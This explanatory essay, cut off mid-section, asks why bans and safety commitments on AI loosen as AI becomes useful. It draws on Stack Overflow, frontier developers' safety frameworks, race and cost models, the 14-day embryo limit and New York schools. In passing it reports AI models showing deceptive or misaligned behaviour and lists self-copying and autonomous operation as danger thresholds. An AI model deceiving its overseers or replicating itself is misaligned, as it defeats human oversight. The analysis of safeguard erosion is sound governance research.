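# Why bans and limits on AI loosen as AI becomes useful

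## What these restrictions are, and when loosening one counts as erosion

A capability-contingent restriction is a ban or limit on artificial intelligence (AI) whose justification or trigger depends on what AI systems can do. Schools, scientific journals, software projects, law firms, governments and AI companies have adopted such restrictions, many of them after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Many of these organisations have since loosened theirs. Some did so because their original worry no longer applied, and others because the rule had become burdensome, even though the worry still applied. Outsiders cannot always tell which reason was behind a change.

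A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next, which lets it answer questions, draft letters or write code. ChatGPT is a chat interface to one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an AI agent as an AI that can make plans, carry out tasks of several steps and act on its surroundings, for example by creating files or working on the web, with little or no human oversight. A frontier developer is a company that builds the most capable models of the day, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines the frontier by capability, with no fixed threshold for a model's size or computing power. Regulators have preferred numerical thresholds, which are easier to check than capability but only roughly indicate it. The European Union's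 AI Act, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and a since-revoked American executive order set reporting duties at 10^26.

### Unreliability bans and threshold commitments

An unreliability ban excludes AI because AI makes too many mistakes. The clearest example is from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions. Its moderators banned AI-written posts on 5 December 2022, five days after ChatGPT's release, and called the ban temporary. As of July 2026, Stack Overflow's *Policy* (2026) still bases the ban on AI tools' average rate of correct answers, which it calls "too low".

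The moderators also explained that the errors did so much damage because wrong answers looked plausible and took almost no effort to produce, while showing that one was wrong often took a detailed reading by an expert. People posted thousands of these answers, and the volunteers could not keep up. So the ban has two grounds, the error rate and the work of checking, and better models weaken the first more than the second. A model that is right far more often removes much of the harm from each post, but somebody must still read the posts, and there may be more of them. Other bans on AI have nothing to do with errors. QEMU, an open-source project whose software imitates one computer on another, banned AI-written code because of doubts about copyright, which greater accuracy would not resolve.

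A threshold commitment, by contrast, should bind harder as AI systems improve, because it is a promise to add safeguards, or to stop, once a system reaches a stated dangerous capability. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) sets out the basic design with the example of a model that could spread expertise in weapons of mass destruction. A company or regulator names a "tripwire" capability in advance, and only models that reach it trigger the difficult and costly precautions. A later piece from the Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes tripwires as capabilities that could pose serious catastrophic risks.

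Frontier developers have since published policies on this pattern, known as safety frameworks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation organisation METR, lists the usual thresholds: help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, a model's ability to copy itself and operate on its own, and automated AI research. If tests show that a model is approaching one of these, the developer must protect the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) against theft, and must add measures against misuse before releasing it. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) say that a framework should also include a pause commitment, which binds the developer to pause development or release if it cannot reach the required level of protection. They scored twelve companies' frameworks and found that most used phrases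 like "may consider" for significant actions such as pausing, which leaves the company to decide at the time.

### Why greater capability strains both

As AI systems improve, doing without them means giving up more, which puts pressure on both unreliability bans and threshold commitments. A firm that forbade chatbots in 2022 gave up a clumsy drafting aid, but under the same rule in 2026, each employee may lose hours a week.

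When an organisation bans AI for being unreliable, each improvement in AI weakens the reason for the ban and adds to the benefits the organisation gives up by keeping it. At some point the ban should go, though seldom all at once, because AI performance is uneven. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes capabilities as "jagged", meaning that leading systems manage some difficult tasks and fail at simpler ones. A sensible organisation might therefore lift its ban for one task and keep it for another.

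As a model becomes more capable, keeping a threshold commitment means giving up more, but the reason for keeping it also gets stronger. Often the same ability is responsible for both. A model that can find software flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers, and a model that is useful to a biologist may also be useful to someone who wants a weapon. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies could not rule out through testing that new models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The companies released those models with additional safeguards.

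The benefit is also easier to see than the danger. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which capabilities improve quickly, while evidence about risk emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Acting early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting may leave society exposed. The dilemma is sharper for a developer whose model has reached a threshold the developer set for itself, because the revenue from release will appear in next quarter's accounts, while the danger is a probability that specialists disagree about.

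### A test for erosion

Whether loosening a rule is erosion or justified revision depends on what has happened to the reason the organisation gave when it made the rule. That reason should be recorded in the organisation's own words, with any figure it named. If evidence or another safeguard has resolved the concern, loosening the rule is justified revision. If the reason still holds and the only change is that following the rule now means giving up more, loosening it is erosion. If the stated reason was never the real one, the test has to start again from the real reason, where that can be found.

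Loosening a restriction only because it is costly counts as erosion here. That is less harsh than it sounds for threshold commitments, in which a developer promises to add safeguards once its AI reaches a certain capability. The safeguards were expected to be expensive from the start, and the Carnegie Endowment's description of a tripwire includes the expense. A developer that reaches the threshold and finds the safeguards costly has learned nothing new since it made the promise.

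American courts apply a related test to government agencies. In a 2025 case about the Food and Drug Administration, the U.S. Supreme Court restated the change-in-position doctrine, under which an agency may change a policy if it gives a reasoned explanation, shows that it knows it is changing position, and considers the interests of those who relied on the old policy. The test for erosion is stricter in one way, since a good argument for the new rule is not enough if the reason for the old rule has not been answered. It is more lenient in another, since dropping an obsolete rule without telling anyone is secretive but does not count as erosion.

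A hypothetical hospital bans machine translation of patient leaflets in 2023. Its stated reason is a trial in which 11 of 100 translated leaflets contained a medical error, when its limit for human translators is one in 100. Three years later it repeats the trial with a newer system, finds no errors in several hundred leaflets, and lifts the ban. The hospital also saves a lot of money, but lifting the ban still counts as justified revision because the new trial showed that the original reason no longer applied.

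A hypothetical developer promises not to release any model that could guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen unless its filters block 99% of test requests for such help. Its next model has this capability, but the filters block only 80%. With customers waiting, the developer changes "99%" to "appropriate safeguards" and releases the model. This is erosion, because neither the danger nor the shortfall in the filters has changed.

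In an unclear case, a city planning office forbids its staff to draft decisions with AI because chatbots invent legal citations. Two years later, with a record backlog and a quarter of its posts vacant, it lifts the ban. Newer systems invent citations much less often, so the reason for the ban may well no longer apply. But nobody in the office checked, and the timing suggests that the backlog prompted the change. The loosening was probably unjustified when the office made it, though it might become justified if somebody checked. An old email then suggests that the director's real worry had been a dispute with the staff union over jobs. If that is right, whether the loosening is justified depends on whether that dispute has ended, not on the citations.

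Rivals make the test harder to apply. If another company has already released an equally dangerous model with no filters, the hypothetical developer can argue that its own release adds little danger and that the reason for its promise has mostly gone. This argument has some force if the promise was about the harm this one model would add, but not if it was about the total danger, because each company can point to the previous release and argue the same. Bengio and colleagues discuss this reasoning, called marginal risk, for models whose weights anyone can download, and warn that small increases can add up to a substantial rise in overall risk. Stelling and colleagues raise a similar concern about the several companies that measure risk relative to competitors, since standards could then sink across all of them.

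All of this depends on having the original reason in writing. As a substitute, the forum post *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* proposes that developers act as if they had written their limits years ago. Its example is an imagined promise from 2020 to pause if AI showed deceptive or misaligned behaviour. According to the post, models have now shown such behaviour or come close. The exercise is a useful check on drifting standards, but it is weak evidence of erosion because no one can prove what a company would have promised in 2020, and people on both sides will remember the mood of that year as it suits them. Even a written reason can be too imprecise to test. Stack Overflow's policy gives a clear reason for its ban, but it doesn't include a measured error rate or the rate at which the ban would end.

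### Four ways a restriction loosens

An organisation can change the text of its rule, and finding such changes takes some work because the versions have to be compared. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected the public versions of twelve developers' safety frameworks and traced individual commitments from one version to the next. Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Where a developer had published some account of its revision, 64% of material changes could not be identified from that account alone, or 30% if a vague mention of the general topic counts. Weakenings went unidentified more often than strengthenings (70% against 52%). For example, Google DeepMind's framework had given a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example of dangerously fast AI research. The later version referred only to "historical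 rates", while the announcement described the capability levels as "sharpened".

Language models did much of Zhu's coding and no other person coded the changes independently, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. More importantly, Zhu recorded the direction in which each commitment moved but not whether the reason for it had been answered, so a weakening in the data is not necessarily erosion. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, also concluded in July 2026 that the largest companies had weakened key commitments, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), but that finding leaves the same question open. Stelling and colleagues observe that without change logs and stated justifications, outsiders cannot easily tell legitimate adaptation from weakening.

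Exceptions can also accumulate while the rule's wording stays the same. Stack Exchange, the network that includes Stack Overflow, tried out AI-generated answers on some of its sites to leave fewer questions unanswered, while Stack Overflow's ban on them stayed in place. DevClass' *Stack Exchange dabbles with AI answers* connects the trial with a sharp fall in Stack Overflow's traffic, which probably happened because programmers now ask an assistant inside their own software. Each exception may have a decent reason. To see the loosening, an observer has to collect the exemptions, pilot projects and purchase contracts and work out how much activity the rule still covers.

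A restriction also loosens when it is no longer enforced. In 2023 the company behind Stack Overflow told moderators across its network to stop acting on posts merely because a suspicious pattern or a detection tool suggested they were AI-generated, according to the notice *Stack Overflow Inc. changes policy regarding enforcement of AI-Generated posts*. Such instructions are the best evidence of non-enforcement, when they leak or the organisation works in public. Counts of penalties are less useful, because a fall can mean either that enforcement stopped or that people began to obey.

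Enforcement can also fade without anyone ordering it. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) applies to AI companies an idea from research on the 1986 loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. Engineers had documented erosion of the seals in the shuttle's boosters. Each safe return counted as a sign that the damage was tolerable, until those who urged caution had to prove a launch unsafe to stop it. Nobody needed to act in bad faith. Such drift shows up only when someone compares the written procedure with what people did, usually after an accident.

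Finally, the people under the rule may ignore it. Unlike non-enforcement, which those in charge choose, unauthorised use can spread without their knowledge. Anonymous surveys, network logs and changes in behaviour around the date of a ban can reveal it. *Unraveling the Impact* compares Stack Overflow with a programming forum on Reddit before and after Stack Overflow banned ChatGPT. After the ban, people posted fewer questions and answers on Stack Overflow, and the answers received more upvotes. This suggests the ban had some effect, but the comparison cannot show how many of the remaining answers came from a chatbot and went unnoticed.

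### Why a collection of cases cannot give a rate

Reversals get more news coverage than rules that stay in place. The Stack Overflow ban, for example, began as a stopgap by the moderators who happened to be on the site one weekend, and it was still in place more than three and a half years later.

The effect on a collection of cases can be large. Let *r* be the true share of restrictions that loosen, *a* the chance that a loosened one gets reported, and *b* the chance that a lasting one does. The share of loosened restrictions among the reported cases is then

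*ra* / (*ra* + (1 − *r*)*b*).

Suppose one restriction in ten loosens, and the news covers half of those but only one in a hundred of the restrictions that last. Loosened restrictions then make up about 85% of the reported cases, even though only 10% of all restrictions loosened. These numbers are invented, but nobody knows the real reporting rates, so nobody can correct for them.

Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing the population before looking at the outcomes. Zhu studied every developer that had published a framework after the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Igor Chirikov, an education researcher, studied 31,692 course syllabi from 2021 to 2025 at one public university in Texas. Times Higher Education, in *Academics moving away from outright bans of AI, study finds* (2026), reported Chirikov's findings that highly restrictive policies had eased in every discipline except the arts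 and humanities, but 79% of the policies that mentioned drafting or revising still banned AI for it. Someone relying on press cuttings would probably have found the easing but missed the 79% figure. Both studies cover narrow populations, though, and measure only written policies.

Barkett and colleagues chose their cases because investigators had documented them so thoroughly. The cases establish how drift operates, they write, "not how often they end in failure". Reporting is also biased in both directions. Restrictions that quietly persist go unreported, but so do unannounced edits and staff who secretly use a forbidden tool. A count of known reversals therefore cannot serve even as an upper limit on how often restrictions erode.

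## What theory predicts about rules that become costly to keep

Theory can suggest when rules are likely to weaken and who is likely to loosen them first. In the simplest case, an organisation compares what it gives up by keeping a ban with the losses the ban prevents.

### A cost model of a ban

Let *H* be the weekly harm that a ban prevents, added up over everyone affected, and *f* the fraction of that harm that would fall on the organisation itself, for instance through lawsuits or lost customers. By keeping the ban, the organisation gives up the tool's usefulness (*U*), loses business to rivals that use the tool (*L*) and pays for enforcement (*E*). If it looks only at its own accounts, it keeps the ban as long as

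*fH* > *U* + *L* + *E*.

Suppose an organisation has 100 staff whose time costs $100 an hour, and that it would bear a fifth of any harm. To keep the arithmetic short, let *L* and *E* be zero.

| Per week | Early tool | Later tool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hours saved per person | 0.1 | 5 |
| Usefulness forgone (*U*) | $1,000 | $50,000 |
| Total harm prevented (*H*) | $10,000 | $100,000 |
| Harm the organisation would bear (*fH*) | $2,000 | $20,000 |
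| Decision | keep the ban | drop the ban |

The later tool does $100,000 of harm for $50,000 of benefit, but the organisation drops the ban because it bears only $20,000 of the harm, while outsiders bear the other $80,000.

Greater usefulness alone is not enough to end the ban. With *L* and *E* at zero, the organisation drops the ban once *U*/*H* rises above *f*. Here *U*/*H* rises from 0.1 to 0.5, passing *f* at 0.2. If usefulness and harm had grown at the same rate, the ban would have stayed in place however much the tool improved. It would also have stayed in place if the organisation had borne more than half of the harm.

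The other two costs, enforcement and losses to rivals, can matter a great deal. Enforcement at $1,500 a week would have ended even the early ban, because the ban would then have cost $2,500 a week to prevent $2,000 of harm. If half the staff secretly use the tool anyway, the ban prevents only about half the harm and gives up about half the usefulness, but enforcement costs the same. Losses to rivals push a firm's decision further from the public interest, because much of the business it loses moves to another firm and is not lost to the public.

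As a tool improves, the harm a rule guards against (*H*) should fall if the rule is a ban adopted because the tool was unreliable. But if the rule is a commitment that takes effect once the tool reaches a set level of capability, *H* should rise along with the tool's usefulness (*U*). The developer would probably bear only a small share of the losses from a very large harm, because a company cannot lose more than it owns.

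The model predicts that organisations that bear little of the harm, gain a lot from the tool and have close rivals will be the first to loosen their rules. It treats each organisation as one person who knows all the figures. In practice, an organisation can estimate *U* fairly easily from staff time, but may have to guess *H*.

### Promises that made sense when someone made them

The cost model does not explain why anyone would make a promise they could foresee becoming costly. In *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), Kydland and Prescott studied a government that announces a policy and later has reason to abandon it, even though its goals have not changed. Economists call this time inconsistency, and the work helped the two win the Nobel Prize in 2004.

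Their simplest version has two periods. The government sets a policy π₁ and later a policy π₂, while the public makes decisions *x*₁ and *x*₂. Everyone agrees on what counts as a good outcome, which a function *S* of all four measures. The public looks ahead, so its first decision depends partly on the policy it expects in the second period. By the time the government chooses π₂, however, *x*₁ lies in the past. The choice that looks best at that point satisfies

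∂*S*/∂*x*₂ · ∂*x*₂/∂π₂ + ∂*S*/∂π₂ = 0.

For the plan that would have been best from the beginning, the left side has one more term:

∂*x*₁/∂π₂ · (∂*S*/∂*x*₁ + ∂*S*/∂*x*₂ · ∂*x*₂/∂*x*₁).

This term measures how expectations about later policy change what people do earlier, and how much those changes matter. Unless the term is zero, a government that chooses the best policy in each period ends up with a worse result than one that could commit to its policy in advance.

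Kydland and Prescott give the example of a flood plain where it would be best if nobody built houses. If the government would never build dams there, sensible people would stay away. But people know that once enough houses stand on the plain, protecting them will be worth the money, so they build there and the government then builds the dams. Patents pose the same problem. Once an invention exists, society would gain by letting everyone copy it, but inventors who expected that would have had less reason to invent.

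Kydland and Prescott stress that the government in these examples takes the whole future into account at every step. The problem is that nothing makes a later government consider how people's expectations of its choice shaped decisions they have already made.

A pause commitment by an AI developer could fail in the same way. If investors and customers believe the developer will stop at the stated capability, they plan for a stop. If they expect a release anyway, they pay for data centres, the equivalent of the houses on the flood plain, and build products around the next model. A pause would then waste that spending. On this account, the developer itself abandons the promise, probably openly, around the time it starts to bind, and its reasons may be true by then.

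The argument applies only if people can roughly predict the later policy and act on that prediction. It therefore adds little when a firm bans chatbots in its own offices. Few people outside the firm plan around such a ban, and a reversal may just reflect new figures in the cost model.

As a remedy, Kydland and Prescott recommend rules simple enough that everyone can see when a policymaker breaks them, and procedures that make rules slow to change except in an emergency. They suggest, for example, that the US Congress legislate monetary and fiscal rules that take effect only after two years, so that a government could not change a rule to suit the needs of the moment.

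### A race in which safety costs speed

In the cost model, losses to rivals are fixed, but rivals also react to one another. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) calculates how far competing teams would cut safety if each wanted to build the first very powerful AI.

Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so adding safety slows a team down. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

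Suppose first that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. A team that trims its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to an equally careful rival is worth *se*, so the team gains ε*se*/μ. Against this, the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and its AI is now more dangerous by ε, which costs it ε/*n*. Each team keeps trimming until the two are equal, at

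*s* = μ/(*en*),

or stays at complete safety if μ is at least *en*.

With full enmity and μ = 1, where μ is how much skill matters relative to corner-cutting, two teams settle at a safety level of *s* = 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. Five teams settle at *s* = 0.2, and the chance rises to 80%. If the two teams halve their enmity, both choose complete safety. A larger μ also lowers the risk, because skill then decides the race more than corner-cutting does.

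The race is more dangerous when teams know something about capabilities than when they know nothing. In the example with two teams, the chance of disaster rises from one half to two thirds, whether each team knows only its own capability or everyone's. The weakest teams cut safety most when each team knows only its own capability. If all capabilities are public, the leader wins, but it cuts safety deeply when its lead over the second team is narrow. AI companies are probably closer to the public case, since they publish benchmark scores when they release models.

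Every team in this model would lose everything in a disaster, but they still cut safety. In the cost model, by contrast, the organisation loosens its rule because other people bear most of the harm. Making developers bear the full harm of an accident might therefore not be enough to stop a race.

But the result depends on the strong assumptions that only first place counts, safety always slows a team down, and each team chooses its safety level once. A developer that can do well in second place, or whose customers pay for reliability, has less reason to cut safety. Armstrong and colleagues present no data on real developers. They suggest that teams could merge, build trust or agree to hold safety above the level that the race would produce. In their model, more teams usually mean more danger. The exception is when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability, because a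 larger field is then less likely to have a weak winner.

If the model is roughly right, developers will loosen their commitments gradually, and each will cite the others to justify it. Anthropic has made a similar collective-action argument about pausing alone.

### Drift without a decision

In the cost model, the time-inconsistency argument and the race model, someone decides to loosen the rule. Jens Rasmussen, who studied industrial accidents at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory, explained in *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997) how safety practices can wear away without anyone deciding that they should.

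Rasmussen describes work as movement inside a space bounded by bankruptcy, unbearable workload and accidents. Instructions never settle every detail of a job, so people try small variations. They notice at once when a variation saves effort, and managers reward the ones that save money. Both pressures push work away from bankruptcy and overwork and towards the boundary where accidents happen.

People can't easily see how close the third edge is. Hazardous systems usually have several layers of protection, so when one fails, nothing visible happens. How close one worker is to an accident also depends on which layers people in other departments have weakened. Rasmussen's example is the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. The people responsible for the ship's design, cargo, passenger numbers and timetable had each tried to save time or money in their own area. Together they left the ship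 less stable and its docking procedure unsafe. According to Rasmussen, if the crew had avoided the final mistake in a case like this, some other ordinary slip would probably have caused the accident later.

Under this theory, the people closest to the work loosen a rule first, and they change what they do long before anyone changes the written rule. Unauthorised chatbot use fits this well, because an employee sees the hour saved today, while leaked client files and errors the employee misses are rare, and a colleague may catch them. The theory assumes that staff have some freedom in how they work and get quicker feedback about effort than about danger. Practice should therefore drift less where a machine physically stops people from skipping a step.

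Rasmussen drew on accident investigations, which leave out organisations that faced the same pressure and had no accident. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* describes a computer simulation that reproduced the drift. The simulation shows that the mechanism is coherent, but not how common it is.

Rasmussen was sceptical of two popular remedies, wider safety margins and safety campaigns. Workers tend to use up a wider margin, and a campaign works only while the organisation keeps it going. He preferred to make the boundary of safe operation visible and let people practise working near it.

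The sociologist Diane Vaughan uses the idea of the normalisation of deviance to explain how drift can continue even when people look at the evidence of danger. Barkett and colleagues draw on this idea in their account of the space shuttle *Challenger*. In *System Effects*, Vaughan compares that accident with the loss of the shuttle *Columbia* in 2003, after a piece of insulating foam struck it. NASA, the American space agency, had known for years about both the damaged seals in the *Challenger* case and the falling foam.

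NASA's shuttle engineers received warnings that were easy to explain away. Some were mixed, because a flight with damage was followed by one with less or none, and a repair seemed to have worked. Others were weak, because they arose in unusual circumstances that engineers did not expect to recur. When damage later became routine, engineers took the regular pattern as a sign that the shuttle was behaving as predicted. NASA also had launch schedules to meet, and its annual funding depended partly on meeting them. It still stopped flights for unmistakable dangers, such as a cracked fuel duct, and the problems it did not fully investigate were ambiguous ones.

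Reviews before each launch did not correct the error because the senior reviewers depended on analysis from the same project groups that had already judged the damage acceptable. Everyone knew about the problem, but the way information moved through the agency hid how serious it was, which Vaughan calls structural secrecy.

In the cost model, the organisation's estimate of *H* falls even though the real danger has not. A run of successes is weaker evidence of safety than it feels. The shuttle had flown safely 24 times before the *Challenger* disaster. If the true risk had been one in 50 per flight, there would still have been about a 62% chance of 24 safe flights in a row.

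An AI developer could make the same mistake if its staff waive a safety test before several releases and nothing goes wrong. The theory depends on repeated decisions and ambiguous signals, so it explains little about a danger that gives no small warnings before a catastrophe. It predicts that staff will believe they are following the rules, and that they will loosen the meaning of "acceptable" before they change the written standard.

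Vaughan also shows that an official inquiry may not end the drift. The commission on the *Challenger* accident told NASA to create a safety office with its own funding and direct authority over all safety work. NASA created the office but did not give it that authority, and safety staff at NASA's centres still got their funding from the activities they were supposed to check.

### The 14-day limit on human embryos

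The 14-day limit on human embryo research offers a test from outside AI. For decades scientists lost almost nothing by following it, and then within a few years they began to lose much more. The limit bars them from growing a human embryo in the laboratory for more than 14 days after fertilisation. According to *Rethinking Human Embryo Research Policies* (Matthews, Iltis and colleagues, 2021), an American government report proposed it in 1979, and a British committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock did so in 1984.

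The stated reasons for the 14-day limit concerned the embryo itself. The primitive streak, a visible line that marks the start of the body's organisation, appears at about day 14. Twins no longer seem to form after that, so some people argue that the embryo becomes an individual only then. The UK's *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990* put the limit into law by forbidding any licence to keep an embryo once the streak has appeared, which it treats as happening no later than day 14.

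When the committees proposed the limit, nobody could keep a human embryo alive in culture for more than five or six days. Matthews and colleagues point out that supporters of the research therefore gave up very little by agreeing to it. Opponents gave up their demand for a complete ban. This is close to the problem Kydland and Prescott described, because opponents made their concession early, partly because of a limit that would not restrict anyone until much later.

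In May 2016 two teams came close to the 14-day limit. The British-led team published its results in *Self-organization of the human embryo in the absence of maternal tissues (2016)*. *Human embryos cultured in vitro to 14 days* recounts that the other team, at Rockefeller University in New York, used a method it had learned from the British laboratory. Its leader, Ali Brivanlou, reported in the university's *New method allows first look at key stage of human development* that the embryos developed normally for at least the first 12 days without input from a mother's body. Both teams ended their experiments by day 14 or when the primitive streak formed. Scientists and ethicists then began to debate whether to keep the limit.

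The International Society for Stem Cell Research loosened its guidelines first. Its 2016 guidelines prohibited growing embryos beyond 14 days, but in 2021 the society removed this from its list of prohibited activities. The working group on the change wrote in *Human embryo research, stem cell-derived embryo models and in vitro gametogenesis* (Clark, Brivanlou and colleagues, 2021) that a blanket prohibition "could inhibit important research directions". Most of the group wanted a longer limit, though some members dissented. The group asked national academies and regulators to lead a public discussion, and said that longer experiments should go to special review only where they had broad public support and local law allowed them.

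Members of the group had given good reasons to wait. Scientists had only just gained access to the second week of development and had not yet shown the public what the original compromise had achieved. Among the critics, Johnston, Baylis and Greely (2021), in *ISSCR*, noted that the society had dropped the prohibition without proposing another limit. A commentary from the Royal Society of Canada argued that the society should not have removed the rule before any public discussion, which might just as well have favoured a shorter limit.

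The 2021 change is a mixed case by the test for erosion. Johnston and colleagues quote the reasons given in the 2016 guidelines: such experiments lacked "a compelling scientific rationale", raised ethical concerns or were illegal in many countries. Only the first reason had weakened, because scientists could now name experiments worth doing. The primitive streak still appears at about day 14, and better culture methods do not change an embryo's moral status.

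Statutes changed much more slowly. In 2021 Matthews and colleagues listed Canada, South Korea, Sweden and the UK as countries with the 14-day limit in law, while Germany, Italy and several others banned research on human embryos altogether. The UK's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority has asked the government to extend the limit to 28 days, partly because researchers can increasingly keep embryos alive past day 14 (Progress Educational Trust, *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*). In June 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British body, warned that failing to reform fertility and embryo law could erode the country's "competitive edge". In December 2026 it recommended a legal limit of 30 days after a public dialogue and an ethical review. Ten years after the experiments, the legal limit was still 14 days.

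The philosopher Anna Smajdor's reading of this history largely fits the cost model. She notes in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body* that scientists started calling for an extension when longer experiments began to seem feasible, and that they stand to gain most directly from one. Norah Fogarty, a researcher at King's College London, replies in effect that the public also wants the research's possible benefits, such as treatments for congenital conditions and ways to prevent miscarriage.

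Both the timing and the order of the changes support the theory. A professional society that revises its guidelines about every five years loosened its rule before Parliament did. But the limit also held better than a simple version of the theory suggests. In the United States, privately funded scientists could legally have gone past day 14, but Matthews and colleagues found that scientists there still appeared to respect the limit. Perhaps they feared that one laboratory's breach would damage public trust in the whole field, leaving scientists to bear a larger share of the harm. Magdalena Zernicka-Goetz, who led the British experiment and stood to gain from a change, opposed changing the limit without more rigorous debate.

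### When evidence came first: recombinant DNA

The rules on recombinant DNA, or DNA spliced together from different organisms, also loosened within a few years, but for a better reason. In 1974 a group of American biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments. They worried, for example, that gut bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and spread disease. After a 1975 conference at Asilomar in California, the US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines in 1976 that prohibited some experiments and required sealed laboratories or weakened bacteria for others. The agency relaxed them substantially from 1979.

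Meanwhile, scientists had tested the fear. Specialists reviewed what they knew about the standard laboratory strain of the bacterium *E. coli* and concluded that it was very unlikely to cause an epidemic. Researchers also put DNA from polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in mice, into bacteria. Mice exposed to those bacteria were far less likely to become infected than mice exposed to the virus itself.

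The technique became more useful in the same years, and by 1978 researchers had used it to make human insulin in bacteria. The cost model would therefore have predicted looser rules even without the experiments. But the polyoma experiment could have had the opposite result, which would have given the agency a reason to keep its rules. No such experiment can settle whether an embryo deserves protection at day 14. Only the people who made a moral compromise, or their successors, can justifiably revise a restriction based on it.

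### What would count against the theory

Anyone can make the cost model fit almost any outcome by choosing the numbers afterwards. If an organisation tightens a rule, for example, a defender of the model can say that the organisation's share of the harm must have grown. To test the model fairly, researchers would have to estimate usefulness, harm and rivalry before they know what happened to the rule.

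The clearest evidence against the theory would be organisations that tighten a rule as the tool becomes more useful, while the harm they bear and the cost of enforcement stay about the same. One such case could be a political accident, but a steady pattern would be a serious problem for the theory. New York's renewed restrictions in schools are a candidate, if the harm to pupils did not grow as fast as the tools' usefulness. Tightening a rule after courts begin to fine organisations for AI errors would fit the theory, because the fines raise *f*.

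Evidence could also count against each of the other theories. If promises with a long notice period disappear as quickly as those a company can change overnight, Kydland and Prescott's remedy does not work for AI. It would count against the race model if developers with a comfortable lead cut safety more than those with a rival close behind. Rasmussen's account fits poorly wherever staff obey a rule until their managers change it. If staff become more cautious after a series of harmless failures, that is the opposite of what Vaughan found at NASA.

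## Schools: from ban to guidance and back to restriction

New York City's school district, the largest in the United States, blocked ChatGPT in the winter of 2022–23 and welcomed it a few months later. In September 2026 it barred most of its pupils from using generative AI (AI that produces text, images or other content on request) in school. Los Angeles, the second-largest district, took a similar path. The new restrictions count against the idea that limits only loosen as AI improves, because the systems of 2026 were far better than the one both districts had first blocked.

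### New York's first ban and its reversal

In January 2023 New York City's education department confirmed that it had blocked ChatGPT on school devices and networks. It had done so in December at schools' request, according to Government Technology. Chalkbeat's *NYC education department blocks ChatGPT on school devices, networks* quotes a spokesperson who cited concerns about the safety and accuracy of the chatbot's answers and about its effect on learning, because a tool that supplies quick answers "does not build critical-thinking and problem-solving skills". Schools that wanted to study the technology could ask for access, and pupils could still open ChatGPT on their own phones or at home.

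The worry about accuracy made this partly an unreliability ban, but the worry about learning would remain even if the chatbot made no mistakes.

By February officials were already reconsidering the ban, City & State reported in *After banning ChatGPT, NYC Schools consider how to use it* (2023). In May Chancellor David Banks, the head of the school system, announced the reversal in an essay, *ChatGPT caught NYC schools off guard*. He wrote that "knee-jerk fear" had overlooked what AI could do for pupils and teachers, and that pupils would work in a world where they needed to understand it. He still thought the early caution had been justified, and he pointed out that schools had always been able to request access to ChatGPT, as they could for YouTube and Netflix. His main example was a middle school in Queens where pupils debated prejudice in AI and checked ChatGPT's answers for accuracy,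 while teachers tried it for lesson plans and grading.

That example partly answers the worry about accuracy, since pupils who look for a chatbot's mistakes may learn from them. It does little to address the worry about pupils who let the chatbot write their essays. Banks had good arguments for a new policy, but he offered no evidence that the department's worry about learning, less than five months old, had gone away. Under the test for erosion, the reversal probably counts as erosion on that point, though a mild case because the old block had protected so little. Klein (2023), in *New York City Does About-Face on ChatGPT in Schools*, could not establish whether the district would keep restricting the site in some form.

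In October 2023 the district announced an AI Policy Lab, which would share its work with a network of about 15 other districts. Its questions included privacy, lesson planning and the ethics of letting pupils use ChatGPT for assignments, according to Klein's *180 Degree Turn* (2023). A year later Banks told administrators and union leaders that AI "can revolutionize how we function as a school system", as Chalkbeat's *AI's new role in NYC schools?* (2024) reports. The city had still not told schools what pupils could do with it. Many schools wrote their own rules, and many others avoided the subject.

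### What pupils and teachers did in the meantime

National surveys show use growing through these years. The Pew Research Center surveyed 1,391 Americans aged 13 to 17 in autumn 2024 and found that 26% had used ChatGPT for schoolwork, up from 13% a year earlier. In spring 2025 Gallup and the Walton Family Foundation surveyed 2,232 teachers in American public schools. Sixty per cent had used an AI tool for work during that school year, and weekly users estimated that it saved them about six hours a week. Both surveys rely on self-reports, and Pew's figure covers only ChatGPT. Neither can show how New York's block affected use there.

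At a council hearing in June 2026, New York City education officials struggled to say how many schools used products containing AI, or which products they were, according to Chalkbeat's *Kamar Samuels asks NYC schools to pause software purchases* (2026). Schools buy much of their own software, and these purchases are not always tracked. Suppliers also add AI features to programs that schools already own, so a school could get an AI tutor through a routine update without anyone deciding to allow it.

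### The traffic-light guidance

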